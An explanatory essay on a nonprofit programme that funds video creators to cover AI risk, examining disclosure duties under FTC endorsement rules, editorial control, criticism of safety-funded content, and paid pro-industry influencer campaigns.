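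However, the Guides probably don't cover most accelerator videos. The FTC defines an endorsement as a promotional message "for a product", and a product can also be a service, brand, company or industry. A video about how people might lose control of AI doesn't promote any of these. In its 2023 notice adopting the current text, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, the FTC also said its jurisdiction "is limited to commercial speech". It was discussing people who buy fake followers out of vanity, so applying the remark to a non-profit's grant is an inference.

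The answer could differ for another payment to the same creator. BlueDot is paying Petr Lebedev of SciencePetr to promote its courses. A course is a service, so those videos come much closer to the FTC's definition than an explainer made with an FLI grant.

For most funded videos, the duty to disclose probably comes from FLI's terms rather than the Guides. Creators could still use the Guides to decide what is "appropriate". The careers adviser in the earlier example could say at the start of each video that FLI paid for the series and show the same words on screen.

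### Disclosure in practice

There is little public evidence of how recipients apply the rule. Lebedev names FLI and the size of his grant on Manifund, but that page is for potential donors, and few of his viewers are likely to see it. FLI doesn't list recipients on the accelerator page, so a viewer who sees no disclosure can't tell whether the creator had no grant or failed to mention one.

A missing disclosure can cause trouble even when the funding is indirect, as a case in journalism shows. In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. FLI was one of the groups in the story. The reporter's salary came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career journalists in newsrooms and receives some of its money from FLI. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained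 to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

### Who decides what the content says?

On the accelerator page, FLI neither promises creators editorial independence nor claims a right to approve their work, though a funder can also influence content in other ways. No public grant agreement or statement from a recipient has turned up that would settle who has editorial control.

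FLI has influence through its choice of creators. Stephen Downes, who writes a blog on learning and knowledge, similarly argues that Tarbell had already exercised its influence by selecting the fellows. A creator whom FLI chooses for views they already hold can be completely sincere and may make exactly the videos they had planned, but the public still sees more videos with that view than it would have without the grant.

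The September priorities are also a documented influence. An applicant with two good ideas will probably propose the one that fits the list.

There is no public evidence that FLI reviews scripts. If it did, its staff might catch technical mistakes, but FLI would also have a chance to remove criticism of its own policies. Before signing, a creator should ask whether FLI will see drafts and whether it can require changes.

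Creators who hope for another grant could change their content without anyone at FLI asking them to. Repeat funding seems possible because FLI prefers creators who cover AI safety regularly, although no public example has emerged. A creator who depends on such grants might decide not to make a video criticising FLI's proposals, and a promise of editorial independence wouldn't remove that temptation. Other income would help, but less if it came from organisations with the same worries about AI.

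### Explicit rules at other programmes

FLI already supports journalism that has clear rules on editorial control. FLI's *Tarbell* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $150,000 for established journalists to report on current and future harms from AI. The Tarbell Center says neither it nor its donors exert editorial control over its fellows' work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell's executive director told Tani that the center never directs coverage, assignments or angles.

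Transformer, Tarbell's AI publication, has a more detailed policy. Under its *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders have no part in choosing stories and don't review or influence their content, conclusions or framing. Transformer also promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one.

FLI could adopt similar wording for the accelerator, but the protection would be weaker. A Tarbell fellow works under editors at Bloomberg or NBC, who have their own standards and can reject a slanted story. Many YouTubers have no editor, so they would have to resist pressure from a funder alone.

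Such rules also don't prevent a funder from favouring certain subjects. FLI's description of its Tarbell grant mentions lobbying and the inner workings of AI companies as possible topics. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects, though it also found a handful of stories about positive uses of AI. It presents the focus on safety and regulation as a sign of the donors' influence, but it doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who may well write about them just as often.

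The Frame Fellowship required 60% of each fellow's content during the eight-week course to be about AI's impact on society, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Both workplace automation and catastrophe counted. The published rule didn't specify what fellows had to conclude, so a fellow could apparently have met it with videos arguing that automation will create better jobs. FLI sets no quota on the accelerator page, though its preference for regular coverage also encourages creators to cover AI often.

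### Does the money manufacture alarm?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has since launched a political fundraising group, blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about AI. Other groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump also use the word "doomers", and accuse the AI safety community of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, denies that safety advocates are raising the alarm to help AI companies.

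Paid content may well increase alarm, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the public's dislike of AI. Existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking of public concerns, which would be surprising if a campaign about extinction had created the hostility. Frightening material also does well on social media whoever pays for it. Drew Spartz, who has turned to narrative videos about how AI could take over the world, told other creators that such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

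A more serious version of the accusation concerns violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an OpenAI executive was among those who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Creators therefore have reason to be careful about how they present a disputed forecast, though none of this connects the attack to any paid video.

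Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, objects instead that money flowing to the opposing camps has polarised the field. She says policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, provides some support for her view, reporting that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. FLI's allies include people from both the left and the right, but this only partly answers Hickok, because her concern is a split over AI safety itself. Disclosure doesn't solve that problem either, since an honestly labelled video can still be divisive.

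Defenders of paid content reply that creators reach people who would otherwise hear little about the subject. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who was born in Kenya and spent most of her adult life in London, posts on TikTok about AI and work. She told the Post that about 70% of her audience are women, that she has viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora, and that her audience might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community. This is a good argument for funding her, but it would apply equally to an AI company that wanted to reach the same viewers.

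Taking the money doesn't necessarily change a creator's mind. Hank Green, whose channel SciShow made a sponsored episode with ControlAI, says he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". He also says he wants to show viewers a variety of views, and has interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship. Viewers can learn from a disclosure who paid for an episode, but not whether the presenter shares the sponsor's fears.

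### Paid creators on the other side

Supporters of the AI industry pay creators too. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a WIRED investigation of Build American AI, a non-profit tied to a political fundraising network backed by technology investors and executives. Influencers first praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. The campaign later encouraged them to warn about China, and marketing agencies reportedly offered thousands of dollars per video and suggested scripts. Some posts carried an advertising label but did not make clear who was paying. Some creators turned the work down.

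Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to promote a series of articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Most of the posts gave no sign of sponsorship, but one carried an advertising label and named Build American AI. The main evidence of payment is a shared system of tracking links, which the investigation connects to the marketing company Urban Legend. Those links often don't reveal the client. Urban Legend pays influencers for each click or other action, so they have a direct reason to exaggerate.

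The industry also has far more money than the accelerator. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections at more than $180 million. That would pay for the accelerator for 150 years at its planned $100,000 a month. The comparison somewhat overstates FLI's disadvantage, because the accelerator is a small part of what donors worried about AI have spent, and the total includes money from Anthropic, which has argued for more scrutiny of AI companies.

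Under its Endorsement Guides, the FTC counts an industry as a product, so a paid video praising American AI could qualify as an endorsement more easily than one warning about it. A court might still decide that both are political speech.
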